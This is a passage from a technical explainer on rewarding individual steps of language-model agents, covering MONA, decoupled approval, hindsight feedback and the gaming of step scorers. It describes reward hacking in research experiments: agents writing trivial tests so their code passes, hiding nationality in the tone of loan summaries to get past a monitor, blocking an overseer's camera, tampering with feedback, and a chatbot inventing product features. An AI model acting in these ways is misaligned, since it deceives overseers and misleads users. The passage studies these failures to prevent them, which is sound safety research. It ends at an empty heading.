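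GRPO has no critic and gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, propose a version that scores turns separately. At each turn the agent tries *G* actions from the same state, and the program compares each action's score with the others. The advantage of turn *k* out of *K* combines these comparisons with the usual comparison of outcomes:

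$$A_k=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A^{I}_{l}+\alpha^{K-k}A^{O}$$

Here *A*ᴵ is the advantage from a turn's own score, *A*ᴼ is the advantage from the outcome, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later turns. The method needs *G*ᴷ⁻¹ trajectories, so eight actions per turn over ten turns would require 134 million of them. Every attempt must also have the same number of turns. TRCA avoids both problems by comparing steps that happened to occur in similar situations.

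GRPO usually divides by a group's standard deviation, which, as with SWE-TRACE's rubric, cancels any weight that applies to all the scores being compared. The division also magnifies small differences. If a rater gives seven of eight actions a score of 0.80 and the other 0.79, the lowest action gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the rater had given it 0 and the rest 1. Normalising step scores separately can therefore make tiny, perhaps random, differences between ratings affect training as much as large ones. Subtracting the mean without dividing keeps the differences at their original size.

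The weight also has to depend on the length of the attempt. If each step can earn up to 0.05, a 100-step attempt can earn up to 5 points from its steps but only 1 from success. With scores between 0 and 1, the weight must be below 0.01 for every success to outrank every failure at that length, which leaves each score with little influence. Changes in predicted success avoid this problem because the intermediate predictions cancel when the changes are added up.

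Adding scores together isn't the only option. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a paper on reasoning models, Cheng and colleagues argue for crediting a step with the minimum of the scores from that point on. For the date-bug repair, the two rules give these values before any baseline:

| Step | Progress | Sum from here on | Minimum from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the failing test | +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
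| 2. Opens the wrong module | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 3. Finds the faulty function | +0.25 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 4. Writes a regression test | +0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 5. Edits the code | +0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 6. Runs the tests and submits | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so an agent can't gain by padding its work, though it may learn to stop early. The rule suits agents less well than proofs, because a mistake that the agent soon corrects still sets the value of every step before it. Here, reading the failing test gets −0.10 because of what the agent did next.

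### Turn-level rewards against outcome rewards

Wei and colleagues tested turn-level PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, with at most four turns. A language-model judge scored each turn for correct format and useful search results and deducted points as the number of searches grew. The judge saw the search results and the true answer, so its scores were not approval in the strict sense. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions:

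| Training | Exact answers | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, outcome reward only | 43.2% | 89.5% |
| PPO, all rewards merged at the end | 42.9% | – |
| PPO, turn-level rewards | 44.7% | 99.9% |

The paper reports a relative gain of about 3.5% over outcome rewards, or 1.5 points in absolute terms. It's hard to attribute this gain to better credit assignment, because the outcome-only figures come from a model that other researchers trained and released, and the merged-reward figures come from another paper. The judge also rewarded correct formatting, which the outcome reward didn't, so some of the extra correct answers may have been counted only because the grading program could read them.

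The training curves are better evidence. Over five runs, PPO with outcome rewards became erratic and sometimes got worse, especially on questions that need several sources, while the turn-level version kept improving. Without the deduction for searching, the number of turns fluctuated and training got worse, and tripling the deduction reduced accuracy.

The GRPO version produced a much larger gap on a simpler task with one search and one answer. It answered 50.1% of validation questions exactly, compared with 33.5% when the same kinds of reward were combined into one total. With outcome rewards alone, the agent stopped calling the search tool and scored zero, while the instruction-tuned model had scored 15.6% before this training. Because outcome-only training collapsed, the comparison with it shows that turn-level rewards can prevent a collapse, but doesn't measure how much they improve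 a run that would have succeeded without them.

Wei and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It solved 65.6% of puzzles with turn-level PPO, 50.8% with merged rewards and 38.3% with outcome rewards alone. The percentages are consistent with a test of 128 puzzles, which would make the gap between turn-level and merged rewards about 2.4 standard errors. If those two versions used the same rewards, the timing of the rewards caused the gap. The puzzles were small, with one box and at most three turns.

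In the 2026 experiments described in earlier sections, the rough pattern is that step scores helped most where the agent rarely succeeded at first. TRCA's agents almost always failed early in training, and its criteria brought a large gain over GRPO on household tasks. Partial credit added little for SWE-TRACE's coding agents and the travel-planning agents, which succeeded more often from the start. TRACE is a partial exception, since it helped agents that GRPO had already improved greatly. Tan and colleagues' unstable runs with turn-by-turn rewards suggest that the reliability of the scores also matters. These studies differ in so many ways that the pattern is only a guess about when step scores are worth using.

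### How far ahead training looks

All of these methods except the separate scoring of single steps let later rewards influence earlier actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action in state *s*ᵢ that maximises all the reward from there to the end:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Myopic optimisation counts only the reward for the action itself:

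$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\ r(s_i,a)$$

By itself this gives an agent no reason to read a failing test, since reading earns nothing immediately. MONA adds an approval reward *r*ᴬ, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects, to the immediate reward *r*ᴵ:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left[r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\right]$$

To train a language model this way, Farquhar and colleagues split each attempt into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary training algorithm on the episodes.

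Suppose the date agent can write a genuine regression test at step 4 or replace the failing test with an easy one. The overseer doesn't recognise the replacement as a trick but finds it slightly less useful. With invented approval scores, and the success rates from the earlier example of a flawed outcome check, the choice looks like this:

| Action at step 4 | Approval now | Expected test reward later | Total |
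|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine regression test | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| Easy replacement | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 |

Ordinary training maximises the total reward, so the agent learns the trick. MONA compares the scores for the first step, 0.70 for the genuine test and 0.60 for the easy one, so the agent learns to write the genuine test. The overseer only has to score the first step of the cheating lower than an honest alternative, even if it doesn't detect the cheating. If the overseer preferred the easy test, MONA would also teach the agent the trick.

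A designer can also choose a horizon between these extremes. With *M* counted so that *M* = 1 gives MONA, the *M*-step version is

$$\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\gamma^{k}r^{I}(s_{i+k},a_{i+k})+r^{A}(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

Training ignores rewards beyond the horizon entirely, whereas a discount factor would only reduce their weight. But when *M* is greater than 1, the reward for one action depends on the next few actions, which have later horizons. Rewards just past the first action's horizon can still influence its training indirectly, in ways that Farquhar and colleagues describe as hard to predict.

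### What the theorems guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues formalise the argument with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each decision to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward used to train that decision. In ordinary training, a path runs from the easy test, through the weakened test suite, to the reward for passing it. Under MONA, that later reward isn't used to train step 4, so the incentive disappears. They prove that a MONA agent has control incentives over the current state, its immediate reward and its approval, but not over any later state or reward.

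The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves the step. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, not everything a trained model might do. A language model may already have learned to plan across many steps, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that it could pursue a hack that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage.

Two further results concern performance. If the approval equals *V*\*, the value of the next state under the best possible policy, then

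$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s_{i+1})\right]=Q^{*}(s_i,a)$$

and picking the action with the highest score is optimal. A myopic agent can thus match a far-sighted one, provided that the overseer already knows how well the best policy would do from every state. But "best" here refers to the measured reward. If the agent can cheat the tests, exact foresight of test results would approve of the cheating, and MONA would reproduce the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

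A more realistic overseer knows only how well an expert would do. Assuming perfect optimisation, the agent then achieves at least the expert's return. Suppose a programmer who has found the faulty function would edit it at once and succeed 60% of the time, but would succeed 65% of the time if someone first gave her a regression test. An agent that imitated her would succeed 60% of the time, while a MONA agent would write the test first and succeed at least 65% of the time.

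This result also means the agent can't learn to combine two unusual steps that work only together if the programmer wouldn't follow the first with the second. Her values give the first step no credit. The agent therefore won't learn the two-step trick with the tests, or a clever two-step repair that she wouldn't think to finish. The designer could repeat the process, using each newly trained agent as the next expert. That would be policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy, so it would eventually find both the repair and the trick.

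The measured reward does not always rise as the horizon gets longer. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a single choice between two paths. The upper path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the lower path gives the same rewards with opposite signs. A one-step agent compares only the first rewards (1 against −1), takes the upper path and scores 91 in total. A two-step agent compares the sums of the first two (−9 against 9), takes the lower path and scores −91. An agent that counts all three rewards takes the upper path again. An agent can also stumble into a hack longer than its horizon if the first steps happen to give high reward within the horizon. The horizon is therefore a rough control for both performance and safety, and there is no guarantee that one more step brings more risk or more reward.

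### The same scores with different horizons

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments and gave both methods exactly the same rewards. Only the horizon differed.

The first was the test-writing experiment described earlier, with ten training runs per method. The researchers had told the model to behave like a bad programmer, because it could otherwise solve most of the problems already and would have had little to learn. Early on, both agents made fewer mistakes over time, though the tests from ordinary training were already narrower. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA's agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary training earned more measured reward,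 but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

It isn't entirely clear why MONA avoided the easy tests. The rater's instructions didn't mention coverage, so ten copies of a correct test should have scored as well as ten varied ones. In an interview with Filan (2025), co-author David Lindner said that the rater probably also favoured more thorough tests slightly, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Even then, he would expect MONA to preserve the model's initial habits, since nothing would push it towards easy tests. Filan replied that easy tests are also the shortest and simplest to write, so a model might produce them anyway. The experiment shows that the longer horizon caused the cheating, but it leaves open whether a myopic agent would still avoid easy tests if the rater rewarded only correctness.

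In the loan environment, an agent summarised an application and then decided on it using only the summary, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers made nationality always predict the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Over five runs, MONA reached roughly that limit and ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in both. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply and MONA's barely changed, so nationality was causing the ordinary agent's decisions.

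The monitor's penalty didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The ordinary agent's strategy was multi-step only later in training, when it came to depend on cooperation between the agent's own two steps. Early on, it worked about as well when an untrained copy of the model made the decision.

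Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, allows longer attempts. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both. The second point offsets the penalty for 100 extra moves, and attempts last at most 50, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total score whenever it can then push in both boxes. The researchers calculated exact approval from a policy that does the task as intended, then added random noise to imitate a less perceptive overseer.

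| Approval | One-step horizon | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Does the task as intended | Blocks the camera more often |
| Noisy | Does the task less reliably | Some do the task honestly, and longer ones block the camera |
| None | Doesn't learn the task | Learns the task, with less cheating than under very noisy approval |

Even with a lot of noise, some horizon was long enough for the task but too short for the trick of blocking the camera. When the researchers changed the boxes so that the trick took two or three of them, longer horizons also became safe. They could find the safe range only because they already knew the trick. A designer who doesn't know how many steps a hack would need has to guess, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend guessing low.

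A further test started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a trick an agent has already learned, as well as keep it from discovering one, at least in an environment this small.

The paper also reports a failed experiment. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training never settled on taking turns, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

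### Strategies that no overseer foresees

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate in advance will miss some good ideas. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder. An overseer would probably have given it low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

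Filan thinks this is a poor example, because Lee thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and commentators seemed to follow the idea once they saw it. Filan thinks a better example is some of the opening moves that Go programs have introduced, which look wrong until someone plays out about ten more moves. Games last around 200 moves, so an overseer who looked ten moves ahead could approve many surprising moves without foreseeing the whole game.

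Lindner expects MONA agents to become considerably better than their overseers, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. For example, he can recognise an excellent research proposal he would not have thought of. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the paper's language-model experiments don't test it. Filan proposed testing it directly by training a Go program myopically on a strong amateur's judgements. By the theorem about experts, the program would at least equal the amateur if optimisation were perfect, and the experiment would show how much better than the amateur it could become. Lindner called this a great proposal and said that such programs are no longer very hard to train.

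Wei and colleagues provide some evidence from longer language-model tasks, though they weren't testing MONA. In one comparison, they split each search attempt into separate turns and trained each turn only on its own score. The resulting agent reached 29.3% accuracy, far below the 44.7% from turn-level rewards with a full horizon. It often earned high turn scores and then answered wrongly.

Most of that loss probably came from splitting the attempts, perhaps because of details of the software, rather than from myopia. When Wei and colleagues split attempts in the same way but rewarded turns by the outcome, accuracy was still only 33.5%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary PPO. The turn scores were also a poor substitute for approval, because an agent that can't learn from later rewards depends entirely on estimates of whether a search will help it reach the answer. The scores instead rewarded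 good formatting and relevant search results and penalised repeated searching.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned the whole approach in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*. One of his arguments is that approval and reward are interchangeable. If *M*(*s*, *a*) is the overseer's approval of an action, a designer can define the reward

$$r(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

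where *s*′ is the next state. An ordinary agent that maximises the sum of these rewards will choose the most approved action in every state, just as a myopic agent would. Good approval could therefore provide a good reward for ordinary training. This is correct but has little practical force. The conversion hides the overseer's judgement of each step inside a sum, and the agent then has to work it out again. The rewards that designers actually use, such as passing tests, don't come from this formula.

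Ngo also argues that myopic training puts too much work on the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait to reward the agent until a helpful reply arrives. In myopic training, someone has to judge the email when the agent sends it. This is a real drawback for tasks that finish within hours. But when a decision's effects take decades, nobody can wait for the result, so somebody has to predict it under either method.

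His most serious objection concerns manipulation. To approve an action, an overseer imagines what it will lead to, and can misjudge whether that result is good. In Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, an agent is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines a book that will sell well, and fails to notice that it will be propaganda for AI. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a plan they would reject if they understood it. Lindner accepts that such a plan could earn the most approval possible, but argues that training is unlikely to find it, because early, clumsy versions usually look strange and earn less approval than honest work.

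Filan isn't fully convinced. He replies that the danger is greatest when an overseer can predict that a step will lead to success but can't see how the agent will achieve it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the success gives the first step of a trick no extra credit, and one who foresees both the success and the trick disapproves. Suppose the date agent's overseer consults a forecasting tool that gives the easy replacement test a 95% chance of leading to a pass. Approval based on that number would reward the trick from the first attempt. Lindner thinks a person thinking a plan through is unlikely to predict the success without understanding the trick, but he agrees that a prediction market could.

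Supporters of myopic training also argue that small errors in approval are less dangerous than small errors in reward. A flawed reward can make a whole harmful plan worthwhile, whereas with approval the overseer would have to approve each of its steps. This protects against errors that vary from step to step, but much less against a misunderstanding that affects every judgement, such as a programmer's belief that code is correct whenever its tests pass.

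In the 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of that time with MONA. They thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify losing good strategies, and they recommended better monitoring and detection of reward hacking instead. In the interview that June, Lindner was a little more optimistic about near-term use and thought MONA might even improve performance where the measured reward is flawed, as it did in the coding experiment.

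The paper makes one exception to its advice. A developer who can't tolerate even rare hidden violations of a safety rule, and who doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all, may need MONA sooner. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to break the rule undetected. The paper compares this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

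## Deciding whether the scorer may see consequences

An overseer can score an action immediately or wait to see its consequences. A rater who waits can see whether a patch failed instead of guessing, but the agent then has a reason to arrange later events because its score depends on them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that MONA's approval not depend on observed consequences of the agent's action. If it did, the score would bring back the later rewards that myopic training leaves out.

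### Six ways to set the approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to step 4 of the date-bug repair, where the agent either writes a genuine regression test or replaces the failing test with an easy one. The scores are invented, but they reuse the earlier success rates of 95% after the easy replacement and 65% after the genuine test.

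| How the programmer sets her approval | What the agent can still gain by manipulating | Genuine test | Easy replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the repair herself | Her impression of the step | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Judges how useful the step is if the agent continues | Her impression of the step and of the agent's plans | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Asks a prediction market whether the tests will pass | Anything that traders expect to affect the tests | 0.65 | 0.95 |
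| Finishes the repair herself in a copy of the project | Her later choices and the tests | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Lets the agent finish in a copy | The agent's own later steps and the tests, within the copy | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Waits for the real attempt to end | Everything that affects the final reward | 0 or 1, averaging 0.65 | 0 or 1, averaging 0.95 |

If the programmer imagines finishing the repair herself, the easy test doesn't help her, and the agent can learn only steps she would know how to build on. This is one of the safest options but also the most restrictive. An agent that compared two parsers on ten thousand random dates would get little credit if she didn't know what to do with the results.

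She can relax this by asking whether she understands why the step helps, assuming that the agent will carry on but without watching what it does next. The agent can then learn steps that she couldn't have followed up herself. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases and used this kind of approval in their main experiments. The agent can still gain by making a step look better than it is, for instance by adding a comment that claims the easy test covers leap years.

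A prediction market or a hired research team may understand strategies that the programmer doesn't, which lets the agent learn more. But traders earn money by predicting the test results correctly, whether or not they warn her about a problem. If they notice that the easy test will pass, she approves the trick without knowing why, as with the forecasting tool in the previous section. The price depends heavily on the question the market settles, and a market on whether an independent reviewer would accept the repair might price the easy test much lower.

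The programmer could also finish the repair in a copy of the project and use the reward she gets as the approval. This keeps the agent from gaining through tricks she would almost never complete, but not through those she completes without noticing. For example, if the agent has replaced the tests with easy ones that don't cover the bug, she can make an honest edit that is wrong and still passes. The agent might also steer her, for example with a note suggesting a cosmetic change.

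Letting the agent finish the task in the copy restores nearly all the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent can learn any strategy that works there, including weakening a test now so it can take advantage of that later. The only remaining protection is that the agent can't learn to exploit what the copy omits. For example, if the copy has no human reviewer, the agent can't learn to wear the reviewer down. If the overseer instead waits for the real attempt to end and calculates approval from its final reward, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

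The easy test scores higher than the genuine one once the programmer consults the market. The market predicts the test results better than she does, but the tests no longer measure whether the bug is gone. If the final check were sound, the easy test would score low under all six methods, and letting the scorer see consequences would do much less harm.

### Where the four kinds of scorer fit

Hand-written criteria usually belong near the safe end, because the designer decides what each event is worth before the attempt begins. Some criteria do use the environment, such as the date-bug checklist's requirement to run the new test on a saved copy of the original code. That result can still count as the step's immediate reward, because it is available as soon as the step ends and nothing the agent does later can change it. If step 4 were rewarded only once the whole test suite passed, its reward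 would depend on later steps.

A language-model rater that reads the transcript only up to the present step is like the programmer judging usefulness, or closer to the prediction market if it understands more than its overseer does. A rater that reads the finished conversation, as GPT-4.1 did in Tan and colleagues' simulated shop, uses consequences directly. Scorers trained on human approval also start near the safe end if the raters saw only the proposed action. Training them on whether users kept an edit for a week would move them towards scoring by outcomes.

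Monte Carlo labelling restarts the agent after a step and counts how often it succeeds, which amounts to letting the agent finish the task in a copy of the environment. A scorer trained on these labels rates new steps without seeing what follows, using what it learned from earlier attempts. If some of those attempts passed by using easy tests, the scorer can give that trick a high score the first time the agent tries it.

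Any scorer can be influenced by outcomes, even if it sees only the present step. This can happen when a designer rewrites a rater's prompt until its scores match the test results, or retrains an approval scorer on labels from people who know how the attempts ended.

### Approval from a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval in the loan environment from the previous section. Instead of a rater's score for the agent's summary of an application, they used a rollout in which a model kept fixed during training read the summary and made a loan decision. The reward for that decision became the summary's approval. They still trained each of the agent's steps only on its own score. Even so, when they changed only the stated nationality, they found that it again influenced the agent's decisions.

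The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In this artificial dataset, the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The difference in tone can be subtle. In one example from ordinary training, a teacher earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The summary describes her as having a very low debt-to-income ratio when she is Welsh, but very little disposable income when she is English.

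Freezing the partner stops it from learning a code, but the agent doesn't need one. The partner already tends to reject applicants who sound risky, and the agent can exploit that. A decision earns +1 if it matches the rewarded answer and −1 if it doesn't. If the partner follows the tone in a share *q* of cases, a summary whose tone reveals nationality earns on average

$$q-(1-q)=2q-1$$

A neutral summary earns at most 0.4, as calculated earlier, so the agent gains from using tone if the partner follows the tone more than 70% of the time. In terms of the incentive theorem, myopic training removes the path from the summary to the reward that runs through the agent's later decision. The rollout adds a similar path through the partner's decision.

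The experiment used a single two-step task with a deliberately wrong outcome reward. The result shows that freezing the model that continues the task isn't a sufficient safeguard, but it doesn't show that rollouts usually lead to cheating. In mathematics with a reliable answer check, a step that helps a frozen solver reach the right answer is usually a good step.

### Scoring an action the agent didn't take

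A score can also be wrong because an action changes the feedback itself, as when the date agent edits the file where its scores arrive. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy. In each state, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, so they are sometimes the same. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the action it asked about.

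Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the true approval of the queried action *k*, and let *c* be the amount that tampering adds to the observed score. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k)+c)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right]+\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\right]$$

The agent draws the two actions independently, so the last term splits into a product whose second factor is always zero. Tampering therefore makes the updates noisier without making tampering more likely on average.

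Suppose an honest edit deserves 0.6, while tampering deserves 0.2 but adds 0.5 to whatever score arrives at that step. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the average observed scores are:

| Action | True approval | Score for the action taken | Score for a separate query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest edit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Tampering | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

With separate queries, both actions benefit equally from the tampering, so the honest edit stays ahead.

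Uesato and colleagues tried this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks encoded the feedback, so an agent could change its score by pushing a block. They tried two versions of each approval method, one using policy gradients and the other using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
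|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Reward the agent can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from switching to myopic approval. Agents trained this way tampered when a block lay on their route to the apples, but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling reduced tampering further. Since 6% of episodes counted as tampering even when the agent had nothing to gain, some of the remaining cases were probably accidents.

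Decoupling also makes the overseer rely more on foresight, because the agent often doesn't carry out the action it asks about, leaving no consequences to inspect. Uesato and colleagues warn that people may find judging such actions harder than judging what the agent did. Their experiment didn't test that, since a network trained on the true rewards provided the approval. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts all scores in a state equally, so it wouldn't cover an agent that rewrites the rater's guidelines to favour rewriting guidelines.

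Decoupling would not have solved the problem in the loan experiment either. If the approval came from the frozen model's decision, a summary that revealed nationality through its tone would still score higher, even if the agent asked about a summary it never used.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

MONA's grid-world experiment calculated approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, and no real overseer has such a policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this with approval from trained models and used the original team's released data for comparison. In that data, agents from ordinary training blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with the exact, calculated approval cheated in 0.0% of attempts and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original experiment,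 so they aren't an independent replication.

The learned approval was the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers. Given the time, the board and the agent's move, the first predicted intended behaviour and the second predicted cheating. Neither learned from human approval, and the second needed examples of cheating, which a designer won't have for a trick nobody has noticed.

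In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. It had trained for 1,536 steps, enough for about 31 attempts of the maximum length, while the original experiment used about a million steps. Most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has no opportunity to cheat. The most useful comparison would be with an agent given ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't cheat either, the absence of cheating would be weak evidence that the learned approval prevents it. Longer training could bring back competence, cheating or both.

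In two of the constructions, the overseer or the agent finishes the task in a simulator. Heath left these two for later work, and the loan experiment suggests that cheating is most likely to return in them.

### The case for hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that immediate ratings are weak because they depend on foresight. People often predict how a decision will turn out from what the AI has just told them, so an AI trained on these ratings can learn to raise false hopes. The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises a shopper on three products. The chatbot knows the products' features, and the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper's benefit is −1 for a product that lacks a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

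A Llama 2 chatbot trained on ratings given straight after each conversation learned to claim that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average rating reached 0.97 while the shopper's average benefit fell to −0.71. Liang and colleagues then had a model simulate the shopper's decision and its result before a rater scored the conversation. This lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised the average benefit to 0.18. The benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the chatbot's own, weaker model ran the simulation. The simulation can be imperfect as long as the chatbot's claims don't affect it, because then a lie about resolution can't change what the shopper later discovers.

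The raters during training were language models, but Liang and colleagues tested two Llama 3 chatbots with 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

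Participants rated the honest and misleading chatbots almost equally until they learned the results, so their ratings immediately after the conversation could hardly have been used to tell the two apart.

Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings feedback closer to a person's real interests. If *N* is the number of later steps included and γ the discount factor, the error in comparing two policies is at most

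$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With γ = 0.9, the bound falls from 9 times the range of a single reward at *N* = 0 to about 0.05 times that range at *N* = 50. But this assumes that people judge correctly what they see. An overseer who sees a clean test run after the easy replacement sees a false success, and watching for longer won't help if the missing test is never restored.

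Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a shopper is single-step reward hacking, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They cite the loan experiment as an example of what hindsight can cause over several steps. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it is safer to keep using foresight and to tackle single-step hacking with scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Their reply depends on these methods, which they acknowledge work only up to a point.

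The shop and loan experiments reach different conclusions with similar designs. In both, a model that stays fixed during training reads the agent's text and makes a decision, and the result of that decision shapes the score. Hindsight helped in the shop experiment, where the results were accurate because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but did harm in the loan experiment, where the outcome reward wrongly favoured using nationality. The shop task also ended with a single purchase, so the chatbot had no chance to tamper with the evidence over several steps. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with many stages would need more adaptable simulations.

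Settling the disagreement would take a task that allows both kinds of cheating. The date agent, for example, could attach a false explanation to a useless edit or weaken the failing test. Researchers could train one agent on approval given in advance and another on approval given after a simulated finish, with the same rater and training budget, and grade both on hidden tests. They could then repeat the experiment with better tools for the rater, and again with a protected copy of the original test in the final check. Approval in advance becomes more attractive if the tools stop most false explanations. If the protected test stops most of the cheating by the agent trained on simulated finishes, and agents don't find new ways around it on longer tasks, there is less reason to withhold consequences from the rater.

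## Detecting an agent that games its step scores

MONA removes one reason to cheat by withholding consequences from the scorer, but an agent can still take a single step that scores higher than it deserves. A scorer that does well on saved attempts can also fail when a model is trained on its scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics scorer on the human labels of PRM800K. It reached an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, above the previous best of 56.5. When the team trained a model on the sum of the scorer's step scores, training collapsed at step 25.

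### Why a well-tested scorer fails

A test on saved attempts measures the scorer's errors on the steps the agent took before training. Training then makes high-scoring steps more common, including those that score highly by mistake. Suppose one step in a thousand is a useless edit with a confident explanation. The scorer gives it 0.95 and correctly gives every other step 0.70, so it scores 99.9% of the saved steps correctly.

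Designers usually limit how far training can move the agent by adding a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original policy π₀. For a single step with score *r*, the policy that best balances the score against the penalty is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

| Penalty weight β | Share of useless edits |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
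| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 13% |
| 0.025 | 96% |

With the weakest penalty, the same scorer ends up wrong about nearly every step. An agent won't learn to make the useless edit unless it happens to try it, but a long training run gives it many chances to do so. Capable agents may also deliberately look for weaknesses in the scorer. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how its scorer worked.

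The kind of error that training finds depends on where the scores come from:

| Source of the scores | What earns too much | Example for the date bug |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | Literal compliance | Printing the whole project to the log to "open" the faulty file |
| Language-model rater | Persuasive text | A useless edit with a false explanation |
| Human approval | Work that looks good at a glance | A tidy summary of a flawed edit |
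| Trained model | Inputs unlike its training data | A one-word step that adds nothing |

These categories overlap, because a model trained on human approval can reproduce people's mistakes and make new ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. The best-documented cases of gaming step scores involve cruder methods.

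### Padding and repetition

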